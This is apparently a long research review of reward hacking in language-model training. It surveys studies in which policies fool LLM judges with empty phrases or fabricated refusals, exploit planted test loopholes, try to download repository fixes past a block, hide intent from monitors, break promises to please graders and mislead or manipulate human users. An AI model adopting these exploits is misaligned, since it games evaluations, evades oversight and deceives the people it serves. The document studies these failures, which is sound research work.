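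It is hard to tell whether the early peak of the 8B policy contradicts the 2022 finding that policy size made almost no difference to where the gold score peaked, because Gao and colleagues located peaks by KL and Raychev and colleagues by training step. An 8B policy that moved away from its starting point faster could reach the same KL in fewer steps, but in the 2022 experiments the larger policy moved more slowly. The KL records from the newer study can't resolve this, because they went through smoothing and other processing that the researchers could not fully reconstruct.

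The scaling law that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026 doesn't settle it either. It combines their two ceilings on real improvement, one from KL and one from preference data, so that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence. It follows that developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M.

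To test the claim about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies on different amounts of this data and used each proxy to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to a prompt. The best gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of labeled pairs, even after they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

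But every answer in these experiments came from the same 4B policy, which the researchers never trained. In the theory, the only property of the policy that matters is how much its answers vary in quality. The law therefore limits how much a policy can gain from a given amount of preference data, but it gives no reason to expect a larger policy to overshoot sooner or find a different exploit.

### A one-line answer that passes

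Sometimes a judge's weakness is so large that exploiting it takes no skill. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case, discovered when a training run collapsed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the reference answer and Qwen2.5-7B's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

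During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions, its entire answer to 94% of them was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar opening phrases with nothing after them. The judge, which had ten times as many parameters as the policy, marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

Phrases like this often introduce a worked solution, so the policy probably wrote them from the start of training and only had to learn to stop there. The scoring also gave it little reason to develop a more elaborate exploit, since each answer earned one point or nothing and a policy that already gets the point 90% of the time has little left to gain.

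Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings, some of them just punctuation, on other judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were widely trusted as judges in 2025. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer 54% of the time. On a harder set of problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space 58% of the time. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced these errors in some cases and increased them in others.

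Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were nearly useless. The judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly few false acceptances, but false acceptances became more common again at 32 and 72 billion.

The researchers suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the answer they are supposed to grade. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the 72B judge's average false acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation. The judge's own ability may therefore have contributed to the weakness.

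To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges remained accurate on ordinary answers and accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though none of the strings had appeared in the added examples. This removes one family of simple tricks, but a test on a fixed list of strings can't show what a policy would find if it trained against the repaired judge.

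### An elaborate exploit that raises both scores

A small policy can also find a much more complicated exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the proxy and gold design with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, which reasons about an answer before scoring it from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, and trained three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against those judges.

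Judges that scored answers without reasoning first produced the familiar pattern, in which the policies came close to a perfect score from the judge that trained them while their gold scores eventually fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, however, both scores rose. The gold score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

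When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it was refusing harmless requests, even though the curves alone suggested success. Each refusal came with several kinds of misleading text, including a made-up justification tailored to the request, and the combination led the judge to treat the refusal as the right answer. The policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected.

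Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions to target this pattern, but the evaluator still failed to detect it. The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the benchmark's creative writing section, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

This exploit has several parts, adapts to each request and fools judges far stronger than the policy. A person would spot it immediately, but by the other measures it is much more sophisticated than padding. The 8B model that produced it answers without reasoning first, so it could not have planned each answer in writing.

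Training may have built the pattern piece by piece because the reward gave partial credit. The reward was the average of all the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, so text that made the judge even slightly more favourable raised it.

Capability also does not explain why the Llama policy found the pattern. The policies trained from the other two models did not perform as well, although one was nearly the same size and Qwen3-4B is strong for its size. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting models.

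Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges usually produced the lower-rated policies, probably because the two groups built their judges differently. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. When they skipped that stage, the gold scores fell just as they had with the non-reasoning judges. In both studies, the policies that the gold evaluator rated highest were generally those trained against the judges that most resembled it. Those judges may have shared the gold evaluator's weaknesses, in which case an exploit that worked on the judge would also work on the gold evaluator.

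Proxy and gold curves can show when the two scores separate and how wide the gap becomes, but someone has to read the answers to identify the exploit. Padding and a carefully hidden falsehood could produce the same gap, and an exploit that fools both evaluators produces no gap. The 1.2B and 6B policies from 2022 had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores but could have used different exploits. The 8B policy from 2026 that peaked early might have found a subtle weakness in its judge, or might just have reached a crude one sooner.

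### Errors that grow subtler as the verifier improves

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a policy's answers while making its evaluator progressively harder to fool. The policy, called the prover, solved grade-school math problems, and the evaluator, called the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

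In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then used reinforcement learning to train the prover in two roles. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. The researchers reset both models to their original weights at the start of the next round, so only the verifier's training examples changed between rounds.

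In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that didn't follow from one another. In later rounds, the flaws became subtler and more localized. In one late example, the only flaw was an equation that did not match the wording of the problem. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The worst portion still scored very low, but the average rose from round to round, as you would expect if a single bad step sat inside otherwise sound work. In a pilot study with design flaws, human checkers under time limits also caught fewer of the later errors.

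The prover restarted from the same weights each round, so it was no more capable in the last round than in the first. But the verifier had learned to reject crude errors, so only subtle ones still earned reward. The prover must already have been capable of making subtle errors, but obvious ones had been enough to earn reward in earlier rounds. A strong model that uses a simple trick may therefore be capable of much more elaborate ones.

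This experiment was deliberately adversarial. The researchers knew the correct answers and rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong, whereas an ordinary policy gets no reward for being wrong in itself. The pattern also depended on the details of the reward. In the main version, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round to find convincing errors. In another version, which prioritised being wrong over being convincing, the number of steps did not rise consistently. The researchers think the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to recognise mistakes.

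The verifier's size also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack verifiers of different sizes. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4 when the verifier had a thousandth.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover so similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

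## Reinforcement learning in environments with known loopholes

If researchers plant a loophole, or choose a task whose flaw they understand, they can count the exploits directly instead of reading through answers to discover them. They can then vary the policy's size, the difficulty of the loophole or the length of training and see how the count changes. The drawback is that a known loophole limits how elaborate the exploits can be, because a policy that can pass every test with one line of code earns no extra reward for writing fifty.

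### Nine flawed rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on small control networks rather than language models. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They measured capability by network size, training length, the precision of the policy's actions and the accuracy of its observations. They varied network size for all nine rewards and used each of the other three measures as a check in one task.

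As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of these sudden drops were in traffic tasks, including the one with the stopped cars on the slip road, and the fourth was in the epidemic task. In the checks, when a traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward hardly changed but its true reward fell. Giving the epidemic policy better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect.

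The type of flaw mattered too. Of the four rewards that included the right aims but gave them the wrong weights, one led to a fall. Of the four that replaced the aim with a different measure, such as average speed in place of journey time, three led to a fall. The ninth reward, which measured speed only near the point where cars merged, also led to a fall.

Some of this harm involved no trick, because the larger networks were simply better at optimizing a stated goal that left something out. In the epidemic task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward included the political cost of restricting people before the danger was visible. Larger insulin policies lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that the treatment became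 more expensive overall.

Some Riverraid agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, keeping it alive without firing. Pan and colleagues don't link the bug to network size. In that task, larger networks generally flew better and also earned more true reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, but weak evidence that it leads to more sophisticated exploits.

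### Model size and a model's grasp of its grader

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran a comparable experiment with language models. The models wrote programs for competition problems, and their reward was the share of proxy tests passed. The proxy test program had three known loopholes. A model's program could fake the comparison between its output and the correct one, end the run early, or interfere with the test setup. An answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the proxy tests and less than 10% on a complete test program, which supplied the gold score. The prompt contained only the problem and did not mention the loopholes.

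The researchers also measured how well each policy understood its grader. They showed it a fixed set of solutions that passed the faulty tests and failed the complete ones, and asked three questions about each:

- Does this solution solve the problem?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a specific mechanism by which it could pass without solving the problem?

Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5 for clarity and specificity. The policy's score is the share of solutions whose three answers all earned at least 4.

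| Policy size | Exploit rate after training | Grasp of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8% | 10% |
| 7B | 48% | 62% |
| 14B | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, below which models developed little exploitation or understanding of the grader. But the smallest model still exploited the tests occasionally, and three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The step from 7B to 14B is also hard to interpret because the two models may differ in training as well as size. The 7B score matches the one reported for a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, while the 14B figures match those of the main model, which has had that training. In the paper's other comparisons, instruction training raised the grasp score by 8 to 17 points at the same model size.

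The result held across three model families. Base models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended with exploit rates of 45% to 50% and grasp scores of 60% to 65%. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 had the highest grasp score, at 82%, but exploited the tests only 48% of the time. A model can therefore understand better how to cheat a grader without cheating more often. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly explains this model's restraint.

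Model size made much less difference in a study of gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves one square at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of gridworlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of them. In one, Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the real aim is to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow repeatedly. At 7B and 14B, this earned about 22 points of proxy reward, while the hidden score for real progress ended near zero.

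Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model that had not trained on the task, earned 24 points of proxy reward by driving proper laps, barely more than the loop earned. With such a small difference, selection would have favored full laps only weakly even if the trained policies had completed one by chance, and Çağatan and Zhao report that they never did.

In another gridworld, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score measures how safely it behaves with or without the supervisor. This score was near zero for the two smallest policies, but reached about 10 in two of three runs at 7B and about 25 at 14B, although the 14B training stopped before it had fully converged. The proxy score also rose, to about 25 at 7B and 40 at 14B, so the gap between the two scores was about 15 points at both sizes.

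Any model that can move can step back and forth between two squares, but fooling a test program requires some unusual code. This difference in required skill may explain why small models readily exploited the gridworlds but seldom exploited the programming tests. A more capable model, GPT-5-mini, also fell into the simple loop. Without any training on Boat Race, it began oscillating between two squares and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating.

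Not all of these failures are clear cases of exploitation, because the prompts did not mention the aim. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so at least part of the original failure came from not knowing the task.

Models also differ in which exploit they use, and size doesn't explain the difference. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four models that first read artificial documents about their test environment and then trained on programming tasks. All four learned to exploit the tests. The 14B Qwen2.5-Coder model mainly interfered with the test setup, while the 7B version ended the run early, and did so later in training and less often than other models. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, also mainly ended the run early, so the difference between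 the two Qwen models doesn't show that larger models choose more demanding exploits.

### The same exploit with more understanding behind it

A policy can keep using the same exploit while its reasons for using it change. Beigi and colleagues tracked their 14B model through training and found that it developed three abilities related to the grader in order. Its ability to judge whether a solution was correct passed their threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict what the tests would accept at step 47, and its ability to explain how to exploit the tests at step 103. The model began exploiting them frequently only at about step 164.

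In one example, the model faked the comparison between its output and the correct answer at steps 40, 80 and 140. At step 40, its reasoning described the trick as a valid way to make the answers match. At step 80, the reasoning expressed doubt about whether the trick counted, and at step 140 it stated that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Across a fixed set of exploits, the share of reasoning that justified the exploits as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share that described them as wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

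So selection can reinforce an exploit blindly before the policy learns to use it deliberately. The policy's knowledge of the evaluator increased even though the exploit did not gain any steps.

That knowledge seems to contribute to the exploitation. When Beigi and colleagues removed the internal activity patterns associated with the three abilities, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy at programming without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. But the removal also led to more ordinary failures and to fewer honest solutions that passed the faulty tests and only partly passed the complete ones. The knowledge of the tests therefore contributed to more than cheating.

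A simple exploit can also become harder to detect as the policy grows. In one experiment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the program that checked mathematics answers accepted any negative number. Policies of 3 and 14 billion parameters learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The researchers then had separate monitor models, with up to 72 billion parameters, look for exploits in the written reasoning. Larger monitors did better, but every monitor had more trouble with stronger policies.

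The researchers attribute this to stronger policies writing better reasoning. A false minus sign is harder to notice in otherwise competent mathematics, so such a policy need not plan to hide anything. On the measures used here, the exploit still takes one step and works on almost any problem, but it is harder to detect.

### Harder loopholes take longer to learn

The same study varied the difficulty of a loophole but kept the policy the same. The researchers put the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, either directly or as a calculation of one, two or three steps. For an answer of 12, for example, the prompt might contain 3 × 3 + 3. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on each version.

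When the answer was given directly, the policy came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra calculation step delayed this further, but all four policies ended with nearly the same reward. The earlier theory of rare exploits would suggest this result when each step is within the policy's reach. But the experiment used only one 7B model, which could already do this kind of arithmetic. It can't show whether a larger model would learn the three-step version sooner, or whether a policy would ever learn an exploit that required a new skill.

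The longer exploits were also easier to catch, so they were more sophisticated in the steps they required but less so in avoiding detection. A 72B monitor detected many of the cases where the policy had to calculate the hidden answer, because the policy wrote out the calculation. The monitor often missed cases where the policy copied the answer.

Other loopholes have proved much harder to teach. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest exploits required only a particular phrase in a comment, and the hardest were difficult for the best open coding models. Each problem description contained a disguised clue from which a model could in principle work out the loophole. The project then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations, including giving the model a second attempt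 with feedback, changing the mix of exploits and adjusting the training settings.

The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, measured exploitation grew about five times more slowly than reward. Even that figure overstates the exploitation, because many of the programs counted as exploits were genuine attempts to solve the task, with bugs that the weak tests missed.

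This contrasts sharply with the 48% exploit rate of the 7B model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Beigi and colleagues used the same three loopholes throughout, so an exploit found by chance on one problem was useful on the next. EleutherAI had fewer than 30 problems per type of exploit on average, so an exploit learned on one problem usually wouldn't work on the next. EleutherAI itself suggests that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a general inclination to cheat from one programming problem to another. The two explanations are compatible, since a model without that inclination would have to discover each exploit separately.

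The failure is useful evidence against the idea that any capable model under reward pressure will soon find whatever loophole exists. But the evidence is limited because the researchers trained only for as long as they could afford, and large developers now train for far longer.

### Closing the easy routes

If simple tricks persist because they are easy to find, removing them should show whether the model moves on to more elaborate ones. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying their 14B model at step 180, when it was exploiting the tests about 40% of the time. They continued training each copy with a different evaluator and did not tell the model about the change.

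In three copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, each copy had concentrated on the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its exploits. The model's ability to explain that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole rose. The policies adapted quickly, but by switching to another exploit of the same general kind. The three exploits were not graded by difficulty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy will turn to a harder exploit when the easier ones are closed.

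The researchers trained another copy of the model on the gold score. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its knowledge of the grader hardly declined. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, the copy was exploiting them frequently again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low exploit rate can therefore hide how quickly a policy would return to exploiting its evaluator.

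Developers have met a similar problem in large-scale training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to fix bugs in real open-source projects. People had already fixed these bugs, and each project's later history contained the fixes, so a model with access to that history could copy them. Before training began, the developers removed the later history and the links to the online copy.

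Later in training, the policy found many other ways to reach the fixes. It tried to reconnect its local copy to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, and to download the history again with various tools. The developers could not turn off internet access because the policy needed it for legitimate work such as installing software. Instead, they added a rule that blocked commands combining a project's address with a download tool and told the policy that the action was prohibited. They then inspected a sample of attempts by hand and found that the rule had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

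The report attributes the new routes to the model's growing capability. This is plausible because restoring a missing link requires knowledge of how software projects store their history. But capability and training time increased together, and the developers did not test a weaker model against the same block. The new routes were also fairly short, so they are clearer evidence of persistence and a wider range of methods than of long or intricate planning.

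The second block also made doing the task honestly the main way to earn reward. With the block in place, the policy's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the developers describe as a new ability to work on long coding tasks. Closing an easy loophole can therefore lead training to reward better work, provided that the remaining loopholes are harder to exploit than the task is to solve.

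*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that exploits also spread during the training of frontier coding models. Under strong pressure against visible signs of cheating, models learned to hide their intent while continuing to exploit the evaluator.

### From one exploit to others

Training could also produce more serious exploits indirectly, if a model that learns a simple trick in one environment becomes more likely to cheat in another. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studies whether models generalize from sycophancy to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that assigns its reward.

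When exploitation spreads to a new environment, models can carry over a general tendency to exploit and not just a specific technique. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to exploit one programming environment and were then tested on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the visible tests 3% of the time before any of this training and 38% after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after learning from examples and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models used different methods on HumanEval than in the training environment.

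These two models are almost the same size and received the same training, yet one ended with more than twice the exploit rate of the other. EleutherAI found an even larger difference between model families. It trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit instead of using reinforcement learning, then tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%.

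The larger model was thus just as able to find new exploits but much less likely to use them. Comparing only exploit rates would have made it look less capable of cheating.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar range of exploits in four environments with planted loopholes. In one, models graded their own answers with only occasional audits, so they learned to report that they were right whether or not they were. In another, they altered the field that contained their score. In some environments, the models found the exploit by chance and training then amplified it. They used exploits more often as they grew more capable, and their performance on the real tasks often improved too.

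A policy that had learned one exploit also tended to discover others faster, and models trained on its output cheated more. IBM Research therefore compares the exploits to general skills. Learning a simple exploit might help a model develop more elaborate ones, but the exploits in these four environments were simple. One was claiming to be right, which takes no more skill when a model does it more often.

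### Siding with the grader

A model might be inclined to cheat in many settings because it has a collection of habits, or because it has a general aim of satisfying whatever assigns the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to detect such an aim with an experiment on o3. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

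To test whether a model sides with the grader over users, researchers trained two copies of it on artificial documents that made opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then used single quotation marks and the second used double ones, both were siding with the grader. The reversal is important because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

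The researchers tested four versions of o3 in this way, all without safety training, on three harmless choices of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the shift towards the grader over the training run appeared whether the opposing side was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. The results changed comparatively little when a conflict did not involve the grader. The shift was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

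In another test, with more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could complete its task only by using it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader valued completed tasks and the leadership valued honesty, and 24% of the time after learning the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

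These results concern motive more than sophistication. Choosing a quotation mark takes no skill, and breaking the promise takes only one use of a forbidden tool. The late version did not need a more complicated method than the early one, and would not have scored higher on the test for using one. A model may also have a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general interest in the grader.

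Motive could still affect sophistication later, if it leads a model to study each grader for weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues expect models with sophisticated, general exploits to be more likely to seek reward broadly, but they did not test this. They also studied only one training run, and the artificial documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

Their results for two other models show that models with similarly sophisticated exploits can differ greatly in how motivated they are to please their grader. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that both learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files, which is a fairly crude exploit. On one of the coding-style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

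## Experiments in which people are the evaluators

Few experiments have trained a model to win approval and then checked how often it fooled real people. The best-known one used small models, and other researchers have since disputed a large part of it. Other experiments have replaced people with simulated users, or have measured how well models persuade people, usually without training the models on those people's reactions.

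### Wrong answers that raters approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave their policies two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a multiple-choice question from QuALITY, a dataset about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python solutions to hard programming problems from APPS. Both tasks have a trustworthy measure of correctness. Several people with no time limit had already settled the answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34.

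The policies were 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder families, which are far weaker than current models. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these same questions, and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The resulting rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

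After training, people judged the answers. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

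| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, raters judging the trained policy did worse than chance.

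The raters did not put less effort into evaluating the trained policy. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the policy. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. Raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were so unconvincing that raters often chose "unsure". The control rules out the possibilities that any reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes more convincing and that the training code could not improve correctness. The extra persuasiveness therefore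 came from the behavior that the imperfect rewards reinforced.

On the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found what it invented after training more convincing. One answer from the trained policy supported a false claim about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Other misleading answers quoted the passage selectively or contained a subtle error about cause and effect. The trained policy also defended one answer throughout, whereas before training it sometimes switched to the other partway through.

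On programming tasks, incorrect programs from the trained policy could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, including tests not used in training. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on their tests. In one pair of incorrect programs, the untrained policy's version passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained policy's passed only 27%. The rater could easily find the error in the untrained policy's program, which was clearer, but approved the trained policy's program.

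By the four measures of sophistication, these answers fall somewhere between padding and o3's timing hack. Each was a single piece of text or code, so it took few steps. The policies had no information about the person who would judge them, although the programming reward had the raters' habit of relying on a few easy tests built into it. The answers were more specific to the case than padding is, because an invented quotation has to suit the passage and a wrong program has to suit the problem, but inventing evidence works on almost any question. They were most sophisticated in avoiding detection, at least by people who had three or ten minutes to judge them, though the full set of tests caught the wrong programs at once.

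Wen and colleagues tested only policies with 7 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show whether a more capable one would have misled raters more often or in cleverer ways.

### Questions the policy could not answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two serious problems in the code for the reading task. The training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check the answer, so training could reward little besides a plausible argument.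 When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their policies each favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

They then repaired one of the two reading experiments, the one with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, after staying near 50% in the original. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to incomplete passages. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but something about the older model or its lack of reasoning also contributed to the original decline.

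The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human raters could show whether it had.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software often truncates text, and they say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. This is a fair defence of using a reward model that can't verify much, but a weaker defence of training a policy on questions it has no means of answering.

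The dispute changes what the control can show. The experiment compared a reward based on the right answer with a reward model that could never determine that answer because it lacked the passage. Ordinary human feedback lies between these extremes. The reading result is therefore best understood as evidence about the effects of selection when honest work is nearly impossible, which is also when exploits should make up the largest share of rewarded answers.

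The programming result is more reliable. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Training for approval also encourages misleading language that takes less skill. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Of these, only paltering requires much knowledge of the case.

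### Exploits fitted to the user

A policy in ordinary RLHF has no information about its rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. But chatbot users reveal a lot about themselves, and companies can train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Carroll, one of the critics above, had earlier co-led an experiment on this kind of training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

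The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. The simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10, and training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. In one setting, a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, and the trained model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drinking, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

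In the most important experiment in this second setting, only some users were susceptible. Each user came with background notes, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

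A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose encouragement gains one point of reward from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone, the crude version of the exploit, lowers the average reward by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Selection can therefore reinforce encouragement only where something in the conversation marks the user as susceptible.

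The mark that identifies susceptible users doesn't have to be related to their susceptibility. In one variant, susceptible users had notes suggesting they liked red, such as a mention of a lucky red armband, and the others liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from notes about gullibility, possibly because describing someone as gullible made the safety-trained model more careful. In another variant, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It made more mistakes, but still behaved harmfully more often with susceptible users (75% of conversations) than with others (20%).

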